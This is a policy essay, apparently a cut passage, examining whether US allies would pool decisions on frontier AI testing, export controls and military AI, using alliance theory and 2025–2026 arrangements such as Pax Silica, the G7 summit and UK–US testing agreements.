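# Whether allied states would share decisions on frontier AI testing, export controls and military AI

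## What it would mean for allies to share a decision about AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some can also help an attacker break into a network. A few companies in the United States build the leading models, Chinese companies build most of the others that come close, and nearly every American ally relies on what these firms supply. That raises the question of whether members of US-led alliances would make the important decisions about this technology together or the United States would make them alone.

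The question is practical because the US government can restrict access to AI chips and models, and has done so. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes two cases. In 2025, Washington required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then later reversed the requirement. In June 2026, an export-control directive led the US developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Allies cannot easily reduce this exposure by spending more on their own AI. According to Brookings, five American technology companies are expected to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union's programme for large AI computing centres totals about €30 billion, including private money the EU still hopes to attract.

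In an alliance like this, the United States is the dominant power, meaning the ally whose capabilities the others cannot replace. Most of the other important allies are middle powers, states with real technical, economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines the term by position in the industry. Under its definition, a middle power hosts no frontier developer and so must govern "models built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax." France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but both companies fall short of the frontier in estimated computing power. A middle power need not be an ally; the paper's sample includes Nigeria, which has no defence treaty with the United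 States.

### Consultation, pooling and delegation

Governments use "sharing" for arrangements that have little in common. In consultation, one government hears the others before it decides but remains free to ignore them. In pooling, governments decide jointly under an agreed rule. In delegation, they hand the decision to a common body that acts on their behalf.

Pooling and delegation are distinct, though people often confuse them. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, scored 72 organisations on both as they stood in 2010 and found almost no relation between the scores (a correlation of 0.02). Members of the International Maritime Organization pool a great deal, voting by simple majority on regulations and conventions, but its staff mostly provide secretarial support. In the Andean Community, the general secretariat drafts legislation and can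 take member states to court, but the members keep their national vetoes. A government that delegates risks its agent pursuing its own agenda, while one that pools risks losing a vote. Pooling also does not require a treaty organisation with a headquarters. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) describes states making collective decisions in informal bodies to which they delegate nothing.

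There are six levels of sharing between a state telling its allies about a decision and handing it over. A block of flats where one owner controls the only boiler can illustrate each level.

1. Being informed. The boiler's owner puts a note through every door to say that the heating will be off on Tuesday.
2. Being consulted. She asks the neighbours which day would suit them, hears that most prefer Friday, and chooses Tuesday.
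3. Common standards with national decisions. The owners agree on what makes a front door fireproof, and each then judges whether his own door passes.
4. A right of veto. Nobody may repaint the outside of the building until every owner has signed.
5. Binding votes. A majority votes for a new lift, and the owners who voted against it pay their share.
6. Delegation. The owners hire a managing agent, who orders repairs up to a fixed sum without asking them.

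The first two steps leave the decision where it was. With common standards the governments write the rule together but apply it separately, which is why two of them can honour the same standard and reach opposite results. Pooling of the decision itself begins at the veto. (Hooghe and Marks are stricter: their scale rewards members for relaxing the national veto, so a body that acts only by consensus can score zero.)

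The power of a veto also depends on what happens when the allies fail to agree. If they must be unanimous to delay a model's release, one government can ensure the release goes ahead by refusing to join the others, whereas if they must be unanimous to permit the release, one government can block it. Any proposal for an allied veto therefore has to specify the default outcome when there is no agreement, and the dominant power will care about that default at least as much as about the number of votes.

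### Evaluation

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its release. It involves separate decisions about who tests the model, who sees the results, and who may delay the release.

In the United States, a small division of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does much of the testing. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after a presidential order of September 2026 told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Companies submit their models voluntarily. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank wary of giving the government the power to hold up releases, Anthropic and OpenAI have done so since 2024, and many of the other leading laboratories have followed. Britain's counterpart,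 the AI Security Institute (AISI), also works through voluntary agreements with developers. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the American centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave security agencies a role in evaluating AI models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency run a classified process to measure a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory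 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That leaves only weeks for an evaluation, so an allied body that needed three months to agree on a test plan would report on a model already in use.

Outsiders see few of the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it. The Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped publishing research, and two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. For allies, the most important unknown is whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raised in October in *The Many Open Questions*. If the framework does, a joint test of an American model would first need Washington's permission.

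Formally, the developer decides when to release a model. The June order authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and an analysis in Just Security argued that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose it without a basis in statute. However, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Both accounts can be right, since a company that sells to the government and needs its goodwill may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. The framework's text is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how hard refusing would be. Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. MeriTalk describes a bill, introduced on 10 November, that would have the NSA review covered models for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's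 recommendations.

Allied governments have even less power over the release of a model. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks authority to act on its findings, and that only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Most middle powers would therefore be pooling only their capacity to examine a model, because they have no power at home to stop its release.

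### Export control

An export control requires a government licence before a good, software, technology or service goes to a foreign person or country. Running such a control involves deciding which items need a licence and whether to approve each application.

In the United States both jobs belong chiefly to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, with other departments reviewing applications. The list sorts items into numbered categories. Advanced chips have a category, but model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, do not. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the category meant for them was part of a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025. Allies have their own lists and licensing offices, but they lack full authority even over goods made on their own soil, because the foreign direct product rule extends American controls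 to goods made abroad with American technology. According to Brookings, the rule covers some chipmaking equipment. A firm in an allied country may therefore need approval from two governments.

Adding items to export control lists is slow when several governments must agree on technical definitions, although one government acting alone can impose a new restriction very quickly. Licensing takes a more predictable amount of time. A 1995 executive order gives US departments ninety days, not counting time spent waiting for information, to settle an application or refer it to the president. This gives allies more time to confer than an evaluation does.

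The information used to decide a licence application is secret for two reasons. The application contains prices, customers and specifications that the exporter would not want a foreign competitor to see, and officials may need intelligence about who is behind the buyer. But a control list has to be public so that exporters can obey it. Allies could therefore agree on a common list and leave every licence to national officials, which is the third step of the ladder. They could also review individual sales as a group, as the members of CoCom, the committee that controlled Western exports to the Soviet bloc, did with some of theirs.

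### Military AI

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, plan supply, propose targets and guide weapons. The relevant decisions are who buys a system, who sets limits on its use, and who authorises its use in an operation.

National defence ministries buy weapons and software with money approved by their parliaments. Buying a new weapon can take a decade and a software contract may take months, so allies have time to negotiate either. National law and policy limit how these systems are used. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Suppliers may also write conditions on use into their contracts. These rules take months to draft, and governments can publish much of them.

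Allied ministers cannot vote each time an operation needs authorising. A commander may have only hours or minutes to decide, and there is even less time when a system is shooting down incoming missiles. The decision also relies on information about targets and the sources that revealed them, which governments guard even from close partners. Allies can instead agree beforehand on the conditions under which a commander may act, or reserve the right to keep their own forces out. NATO's formal design fits this pattern. Its members have entrusted some work to common bodies but kept their vetoes, so Hooghe and Marks gave it 0.28 for delegation and zero for pooling, on a scale that runs to one.

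### Abandonment and entrapment

The United States and its allies see each of these decisions differently, and the standard explanation comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder 1984) examines two fears that Michael Mandelbaum had identified a few years earlier. Abandonment is the fear that an ally will not help when needed. Entrapment is the fear that an ally will pull a state into a conflict over interests the state does not share, or shares only in part. A government cannot simply reduce both, because supporting an ally makes abandonment less likely but may encourage the ally to take risks, while restraining the ally may lead it to doubt the alliance and leave (Peh, Park and Paik 2026).

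Allies do not all feel these fears equally. Snyder distinguishes direct dependence, a state's need for its ally's help, from indirect dependence, its interest in keeping the ally out of an adversary's hands. NATO's European members depended directly on the United States, which depended on them indirectly because it wanted to contain the Soviet Union. In AI, the United States also depends directly on its allies to some extent. Brookings lists lithography systems, wafers and high-bandwidth memory among the products that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to the American industry.

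Snyder also observed that a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more leverage over its ally, while a firm, explicit one gives it more leverage over its adversary. This seems to me the most useful point in his account for AI.

When Washington grants allies access to models case by case, its commitment stays ambiguous, and it can ask for something in return at each renewal. A standing rule on access would end both the ambiguity and the bargaining. The United States therefore has a reason, besides any worry about leaks or delay, to stop at consultation, which requires little of it. It also has its own fear of entrapment, since a common rule could hold back an American release or operation because of an ally's domestic politics.

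A shared decision would mainly protect the weaker partner against abandonment, because Washington could not withdraw a model or a chip without the consent of others. It would also make that partner partly responsible for the outcome. A government that helps decide on chip exports to China will find it harder to tell Beijing, or its own manufacturers, that the restriction was someone else's idea. Some allies may prefer to comply with a rule the United States made alone, so that they can still complain about it.

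Snyder thought these fears were weaker when two superpowers face each other, because the allies have nowhere else to go and the superpower has little reason to let them go. The allies and the superpower can then quarrel without much risk to the alliance, and the superpower can refuse to share decisions without losing its partners. It is uncertain how far this holds for AI, because Chinese developers offer models close to the frontier that anyone can download at very low cost, so an ally can partly switch suppliers and still stay in the alliance.

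The design of an arrangement may also affect whether states will share decisions. Hooghe and Marks found that states are less willing to pool authority in organisations with a broad remit, where they could be outvoted on many issues that are sensitive at home, and that organisations with many members tend to pool more. This suggests that a body confined to testing models would be more likely to get binding votes than one that also covered chips and weapons, though a small club of allies would probably keep its vetoes. The finding is a pattern across organisations as they stood in 2010, none of which existed to govern AI.

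There are three views on what allies will or should do. The first is that each ally will keep separate ties to Washington, because access to American models and chips matters more to it than a say in common rules. The second is that the United States will lead a bloc with shared rules, because its restrictions work only if they also hold in allied factories and markets. The third is that allies should make decisions together without the United States, because otherwise they would have no choice when Washington changes its mind.

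## The view that allies will keep separate ties to Washington

Washington might offer an allied government early use of the best American models, a supply of chips, and intelligence about how attackers use AI. A group of other allies might offer it a vote on common rules, but the group's members have no frontier model and buy most of their AI chips from American companies. The American offer would do more to help a bank that is under attack now, and joining the group might put that offer at risk. Britain has had a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons since its 1958 agreement with the United States.

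The United States also has reason to deal with allies one at a time, because a group can compare terms and hold out together. Washington could break up such a group by making one member a better offer. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) doubts that Britain, for example, would refuse large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls.

### Why the United States built separate alliances in Asia

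After the Second World War the United States joined most of Western Europe in NATO, but it signed separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In *Powerplay*, the political scientist Victor Cha (2009) traced the difference to American fears about the Asian allies. American officials feared entrapment, meaning that the fiercely anticommunist rulers of South Korea and Taiwan might start a war to strengthen their position at home and pull the United States into a larger one. But the officials felt they could not stay away, because they believed that the fall of one small country to communism could set off a chain of others.

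The United States therefore needed both to protect these governments and to restrain them. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations calculated that tight bilateral alliances would do this best. Each ally would depend on the United States alone, whereas allies in a regional organisation might have combined against American wishes. Cha calls this strategy a "powerplay". The Asian Review of Books' *Powerplay* explains that, in Cha's account, Washington deliberately chose separate treaties to control allies it trusted less.

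Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein published a rival explanation in the journal *International Organization* in 2002. They argued that American officials saw West Europeans as roughly equal members of a shared community, and so as suitable partners in a common institution, but saw Asians as alien and in some ways inferior. They accepted that power and outside threats mattered, but thought neither was enough to explain the difference between the two regions without identity as well.

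If Cha is right, Washington will negotiate separately on AI with each ally that is much weaker and that it does not fully trust. The US lead in AI is about as large over Germany as over South Korea, so under his theory Europeans should expect separate deals too. If Hemmer and Katzenstein are right, the allies that Americans regard as most like themselves, such as Britain, Canada and Australia, should be the first to get a joint institution.

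So far Britain has received much the same bilateral deal as Japan and South Korea, which fits Cha's theory better. But his mechanism applies only partly to AI. Washington worries that allies might leak a model, resell chips or regulate American companies, and it can address the first two through licence conditions. The Trump administration also prefers to bargain with one country at a time over trade, security and technology together. That preference would produce the same deals whichever theory is right, so the deals are weak evidence for either.

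### Whether middle powers should regulate AI or adopt it

Those who both predict and recommend separate ties can appeal to accountability. Voters can, at the next election, remove a government that lets a dangerous model into their hospitals, but they cannot remove foreign ministers who outvote their government in an allied committee.

This argument is less persuasive because allied voters do not control the important decisions now. When Washington restricts a model, German and Japanese users may lose access to it too, though they cannot vote in American elections. Keeping decisions national keeps an allied government accountable to its voters only for the decisions it makes, such as whether its army buys a system.

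A more practical argument is that middle powers have little chance of constraining the companies that build frontier models. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this case in January 2026 in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, addressed to AI safety advocates who hoped to influence American developers from abroad. He argues that foreign regulation works best while few politicians are paying attention. Officials write technical rules, companies adapt, and the rules are hard to undo by the time anyone important objects. He thinks Europe's data protection law succeeded this way.

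AI no longer gets so little attention. If an EU safety requirement became expensive, a developer could ask the US government to threaten retaliation, and Leicht doubts that the EU would then enforce its rule. He also argues that a middle power has limited leverage over Washington, and that any leverage it uses on rules that benefit the whole world is not available for its own economy or security.

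Researchers disagree about whether European rules would change American models even if they were enforced. Schwab and colleagues describe two positions. The first is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents for Europe, so the rules have little effect elsewhere. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a separate version for each market would cost too much, so the code becomes a global baseline for the companies that signed it. Leicht's objection applies in both cases, because it concerns political will. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful than Leicht that middle powers could play a modest role. They doubt that these states, acting individually, could write treaties that bind frontier laboratories, but think they could build the machinery around such treaties.

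Leicht suggests that middle powers instead concentrate on what happens once a model exists. They could strengthen their defences against misuse and prepare for the possibility that income moves from their workers to American AI companies. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) describe adapting frontier AI to government and the economy as the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead.

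A commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, agrees about adoption but reaches a different conclusion about alliances. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, by Broderick McDonald and two co-authors, argues that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, provided that organisations build it into what they do. It proposes that Britain and Canada buy systems together, share standards and test jointly, and later admit other allies in Europe and Asia. It does not recommend that each country make its own arrangement with Washington, because a joint buyer can bargain for lower prices and a company can pass one set of tests for several markets.

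RUSI's authors also disagree with Leicht about how good a model has to be. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that there may be no such thing as good enough in cyber defence or financial trading, because the standard is whatever the opponent is using. This matters a great deal to the case for separate ties. If RUSI's authors are right, an ally can manage with models a few months old, including those that anyone can download, and has little reason to make concessions for early access. The American offer is worth large concessions only if Leicht is right that allies need frontier models.

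### What the bilateral agreements give an ally

In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on testing AI. Under the memorandum, which was not legally binding, the two governments planned to exchange staff, share information and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They went further before the end of that year, when their institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release.

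The work continued under President Trump. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that both companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations, which CAISI had completed in partnership with AISI. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

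Britain benefits considerably from the agreement. Its testers learn what a new model can do, sometimes before the public has it, and their findings can lead a developer to fix a weakness. But the agreement gives Britain no right to decide anything. Britain cannot make a developer submit a model or delay a release, and it cannot stop Washington from ending the cooperation. The request in September 2026 to hold models back from AISI shows how much the arrangement depends on goodwill.

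The technology deals of 2025 cover more subjects but commit the parties to less. Britain signed one in September on AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power, and Japan and South Korea signed their own in October. The governments promised joint research and closer work between government testing bodies, and announced the deals alongside large private investments. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, also describe an agreement with Japan that deals partly with critical materials for AI and a partnership with India on digital infrastructure and "pro-innovation regulation".

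Such a deal gives an ally investment and regular contact with American officials, which amounts to consultation at most. The ally can also lose the deal over an unrelated issue. In December 2025, Washington suspended its deal with Britain during a trade dispute that included food standards. In *Cut Off*, Leicht treats the use of food standards to stall technology deals as typical of an administration that combines all its forms of leverage.

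The American AI export programme offers other countries practical support as well as promises of cooperation. President Trump ordered it in July 2025 to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad, with chips, data storage, models, security and applications in one package. According to Scott and Pan, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios presented the details at the AI summit in India in 2026. Leading AI companies from partner countries can have their products included in the American package, and public lenders will help finance purchases. A new technology corps within the Peace Corps will help foreign governments use AI in public services.

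A country with little computing infrastructure could get a working system this way much sooner than by building one. But it would have only a customer's contractual rights, with no say in who else may buy the package or when Washington may restrict it. Scott and Pan, who want the programme to succeed, report that allies fear an American "kill switch". They recommend that allies help write the security standards for exported systems and that Washington give better assurances that services will continue in a crisis, which implies that the programme does not yet provide either.

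Leicht has proposed a firmer bargain, in which a country hosts American companies' data centres, supplying sites, energy or money, in exchange for a contractual guarantee of access to their models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said this access should at least match what the American commercial market gets. If a company broke its promise, the host could cut the power and leave it with an expensive data centre it couldn't use. If the US government restricted access, it would anger American companies that had already spent the money. The host still wouldn't have a veto, because Washington could impose the restriction despite the companies' anger.

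### Whether access will last

The case for separate ties depends on five claims:

1. Access to the best American models, chips and intelligence is worth more to an ally than a vote in a group that lacks them.
2. Washington gives better terms to an ally that deals with it alone.
3. Middle powers cannot do much to constrain how American companies develop AI.
4. Voters can hold their own government to account for security decisions, but not an allied committee.
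5. An ally that stays close to Washington will keep its access.

The fifth claim is the most open to doubt, and much of the evidence against it comes from Leicht himself. In *Cut Off* (May 2026), he described three pressures that would make access to frontier models scarce. Developers want to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and to stop rivals from training cheaper models on their outputs. They are also short of computing power, and each new user of a frontier model, unlike a new user of ordinary software, takes up chips that could serve someone else. And once the US government controls who gets a model, it can use that control to win concessions on other matters.

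Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* the following month, on the weekend when the export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend its two models. He concluded that no ally could truly rely on American frontier AI under such an administration, and estimated that an allied laboratory able to match it would cost about $500 billion over four years. According to Reed's summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said middle powers should band together and build their own frontier models. He is more doubtful in the essay, where he expects that governments will not pay for the project and still thinks access deals are their best chance.

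Leicht has since returned to supporting integration with American laboratories, judging by a hostile account from the economist Cristina Caffarra. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra 2026) reports that he now accepts that Europe has valuable industrial data and expertise but maintains that it lacks frontier models of its own. She thinks that combining European industry with American models would let American companies capture more of the European economy. Leicht's view of Washington's reliability has therefore changed much more than his view of what allies can realistically do.

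The first and fifth claims are also in tension. The more a frontier model matters to a country's economy and defences, the more an ally will give for access to it, but the more the United States gains by keeping it at home or rationing it. If last year's models were good enough, access to frontier models would probably last but would not be worth much.

Allies may keep separate ties to Washington even if they think their access is insecure, because each may expect to fare better alone than in a group that has annoyed Washington. Leicht considers it unlikely that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join a coalition to build a frontier model. Chatham House calls deliberate alignment with either the United States or China the most coherent path for many middle powers, but its paper *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) warns that alignment does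 not guarantee access to the most advanced models in a crisis.

The evidence from governments' actions so far is mixed. Scott and Pan found that in early 2026 allies favouring local suppliers over American ones was still "more a risk than a reality". In the autumn, twenty countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Australia and Canada signed it but Britain did not. Britain's absence fits the prediction. Australia and Canada did sign, but the statement commits them to little, so they have not yet shown that they would risk their own access for a common rule.

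Whether allies keep separate ties to Washington depends largely on how it restricts models in future. If it cuts off most countries but spares its favourites, each ally has a strong reason to stay close and keep away from any rival group. But the suspension of June 2026 removed the models from everyone, including allies with excellent relations with Washington.

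## The view that the United States will lead a bloc with shared rules

Those who expect the United States to lead a bloc start from the problem that an export ban works only if the governments of other suppliers adopt it too. Suppose the United States forbids its companies to sell a chipmaking machine to China, but a Japanese company makes a similar one. If Japan imposes no ban of its own, the Chinese factory buys the Japanese machine, and the American ban does little except lose an American company a customer.

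The AI supply chain has few suppliers, and most of those outside the United States are in allied countries or Taiwan. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the chain involve only one to three companies. Each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. ASML in the Netherlands builds lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean companies supply other steps. A few governments could therefore run controls with few gaps, but if one stayed out, the others might be unable to make up for it.

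Washington can compel some of this cooperation through the foreign direct product rule. But Washington relies on allied customs officers and prosecutors to catch smugglers in their own countries, and a government that resents a rule may enforce it slowly. On this view, Washington will eventually offer allies a say in the rules so that allies enforce them willingly.

### Why a leading state might accept limits

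The theory behind this expectation comes from the political scientist G. John Ikenberry. His *After Victory* (2001) is about what a state does when it has won a major war and is far stronger than all the others. It can dominate them, withdraw, or build an order that they accept. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so they have reason to resist it or look for other partners. The winner also knows that its advantage will not last.

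Ikenberry's solution is strategic restraint. The leading state agrees to rules and institutions that limit how it can use its power, and in return the weaker states take part in the order it has built. The leader loses some freedom of action now, but it spends less on enforcement and gets an order that may outlast its advantage. He compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and thinks restraint went furthest in the last, when the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and the new economic institutions. Its promises were believable partly because those institutions became hard to leave, and partly because the United States was an open democracy, so allied governments could see how it made decisions and lobby it.

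Snyder's account suggested the opposite policy, because a vague commitment lets Washington ask for something at each renewal. Under Ikenberry's theory, however, allies who expect more demands will invest in alternatives.

Which consideration matters more probably depends on how long American officials expect to keep their lead in AI. If they think AI will speed up AI research and widen that lead, they have little reason to make concessions for cooperation they may never need. If they think Chinese developers will catch up, it makes sense to commit allies to common rules now, while the United States still has the most to offer.

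Realists such as Randall Schweller doubt that institutions restrain a leading state much. The Soviet threat may have held the Western allies together after 1945, regardless of what Washington promised. If so, fear of China could produce an AI bloc in which the United States gives up nothing. The fact that allies have joined an American arrangement therefore does not confirm Ikenberry's theory. Confirming it would require evidence of a rule that stops Washington from doing something it wants to do.

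### A joint project to build frontier models

Belfield makes one of the most ambitious proposals for such a bloc, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI" in which governments and companies would jointly build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models on them. The members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European states such as the Netherlands or France. The companies could include Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic.

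People often call proposals like this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield prefers to compare his proposal to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, because frontier AI has military uses and he would keep adversaries out. Allies joined the F-35 programme in tiers based on what they paid, and their tier determined how early they got the aircraft and how much technology they received.

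The allies would contribute money, researchers, energy and their parts of the chip supply chain. In return, people in member countries could use the finished models over the internet. Alternatively, the partnership could send the model weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would adapt the models and offer them locally. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or trained the models to do something dangerous.

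The partnership would get its chips in stages. Other buyers would already have ordered the current generation, so the members would promise to buy the next one and use it for a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, they would buy each new generation, roughly every one or two years. Eventually chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it for a set period. Private companies could still legally train frontier models but would lack the chips, so they would have to join the partnership or work with smaller models.

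Belfield considers letting members decide by consensus, by majority, or by votes weighted by contribution, but thinks each risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects that Washington would decide and would notify or consult the others, which puts his proposal on the first two steps of the ladder. Allies could set conditions before joining and threaten to leave, so he thinks Washington would have to act in ways most of them could accept.

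In the same paper, he also describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which he compares to distributing a veto. He does not include this in the partnership, so even under this plan allies would share the models but not the decisions.

He concedes that an allied project has drawbacks. He compares private, national and allied projects on seven properties and, in his judgement, the allied one ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. He says the debate is unsettled. Including more countries creates more opportunities for espionage, and he cites Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy in the American atomic bomb project, who held British citizenship. Merging perhaps four frontier projects into one would concentrate power and reduce the variety of approaches.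 The partnership would also be more bureaucratic than a market. The F-35 programme, for example, became notorious for delays and overspending.

One of his main arguments has weakened since he made it in September 2024. He thought Washington would welcome allied money because a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company" even for the largest firms. But the largest American companies together now plan to invest on that scale without allied money, so it matters less to Washington than it did, though allied chipmaking matters as much as ever.

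### The June 2026 G7 summit

At the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June, shortly after the suspension of Anthropic's two models, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition at a closed-door lunch with President Trump and other leaders. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, attributes this account to two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC.

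According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*, Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on safe access to advanced models and on trade rules for chips that exclude China. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum with shared testing standards and expert reviews. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, and an OpenAI executive said other non-American leaders accepted that the United States would take a leading role in setting standards. This is weak evidence of what governments would accept, because it comes from anonymous accounts and a company with a stake in the outcome.

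The leaders were more guarded in public. Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reported that President Macron criticised American restrictions on foreigners' use of advanced models, while Carney spoke of reducing dependence on a few AI providers and learning from the recent disruptions. Carney's positions are compatible, because a country can accept American leadership on standards and still want another supplier in case Washington cuts it off.

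The lunch produced no binding commitments. In their statement on growth, the leaders of the G7 (2026) gave their finance ministers and central bank governors a task on frontier AI. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* described the task as assessing frontier AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and labour markets. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models.

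The G7 Research Group, which follows the summits, thought the substance of the digital commitments more than made up for their small number. This seems generous for frontier AI, because an assessment by finance officials does not change anyone's access to a model.

The G7's need for unanimity also limits what it could do for allies. Macron said in remarks published by the G7 Research Group that the leaders had adopted nine statements unanimously, so any leader could block a sentence. But if the leaders cannot agree on access to American models, US rules stay in force. The veto therefore protects the United States much better than it protects the other members.

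### Pax Silica

The closest existing arrangement to a US-led bloc is Pax Silica, which covers the security of AI supply chains. The State Department launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025, when the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed a declaration. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, the signatories pledged to secure supplies for the AI industry, cooperate on advanced technology and respond together to unfair trade practices such as dumping.

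Unlike earlier American efforts, the arrangement covers minerals, energy, chips and computing infrastructure together. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* argues that Washington chose members for what they could supply. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money to invest. The group differs from the liberal democracies in Belfield's plan, and some of its members have no defence treaty with the United States.

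Membership of Pax Silica grew quickly. India, which was not part of the launch, signed on the last day of its AI summit in early 2026, sooner than Bhandari (2026) had expected. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June, after France initially opposed EU entry. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. About 10 other governments had signed only a separate, looser "AI Opportunity Statement", which had 35 signatories in all.

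The Netherlands was an important addition because of ASML. The Dutch government had attended the launch without signing, and the Atlantic Council reported that it was still holding out some months later despite repeated American approaches. The EU's entry could also strengthen Europe's bargaining position, but only if its members agree on what to ask for. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens it in negotiations, and that American strategy treats a divided Europe as easier to manage.

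### The draft letter on rival initiatives

In July 2026, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. The signatories included Kazakhstan, which had joined Pax Silica in June and has critical minerals that the United States wants.

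On 14 August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The drafters called signing the Pax Silica declaration "a commitment" that could not be combined with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to Prothom Alo's reprint of the report, *US to tell dozens of partner countries to pick sides*. They did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries could not "have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters did not know when Washington would send it or whether officials would change it first.

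If Washington sends the letter in that form, Pax Silica will have a rule of membership. But the State Department drafted the letter, and nothing in the Reuters account suggests that the other members would vote on it or on expelling a country that disobeyed. Expulsion may not be a severe penalty either, since Reuters describes the main benefit of membership as access to shared investment opportunities, which a country with valuable minerals might find elsewhere.

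Washington has kept its own channel to Beijing. According to VOA, the US Treasury secretary said in November that the two governments would work out ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. Talking to China is different from joining an organisation it leads, but the allies have no evident say over what Washington discusses with Beijing, even though the draft letter would limit their own dealings with it.

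### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. The other nine signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. It is unclear whether they did.

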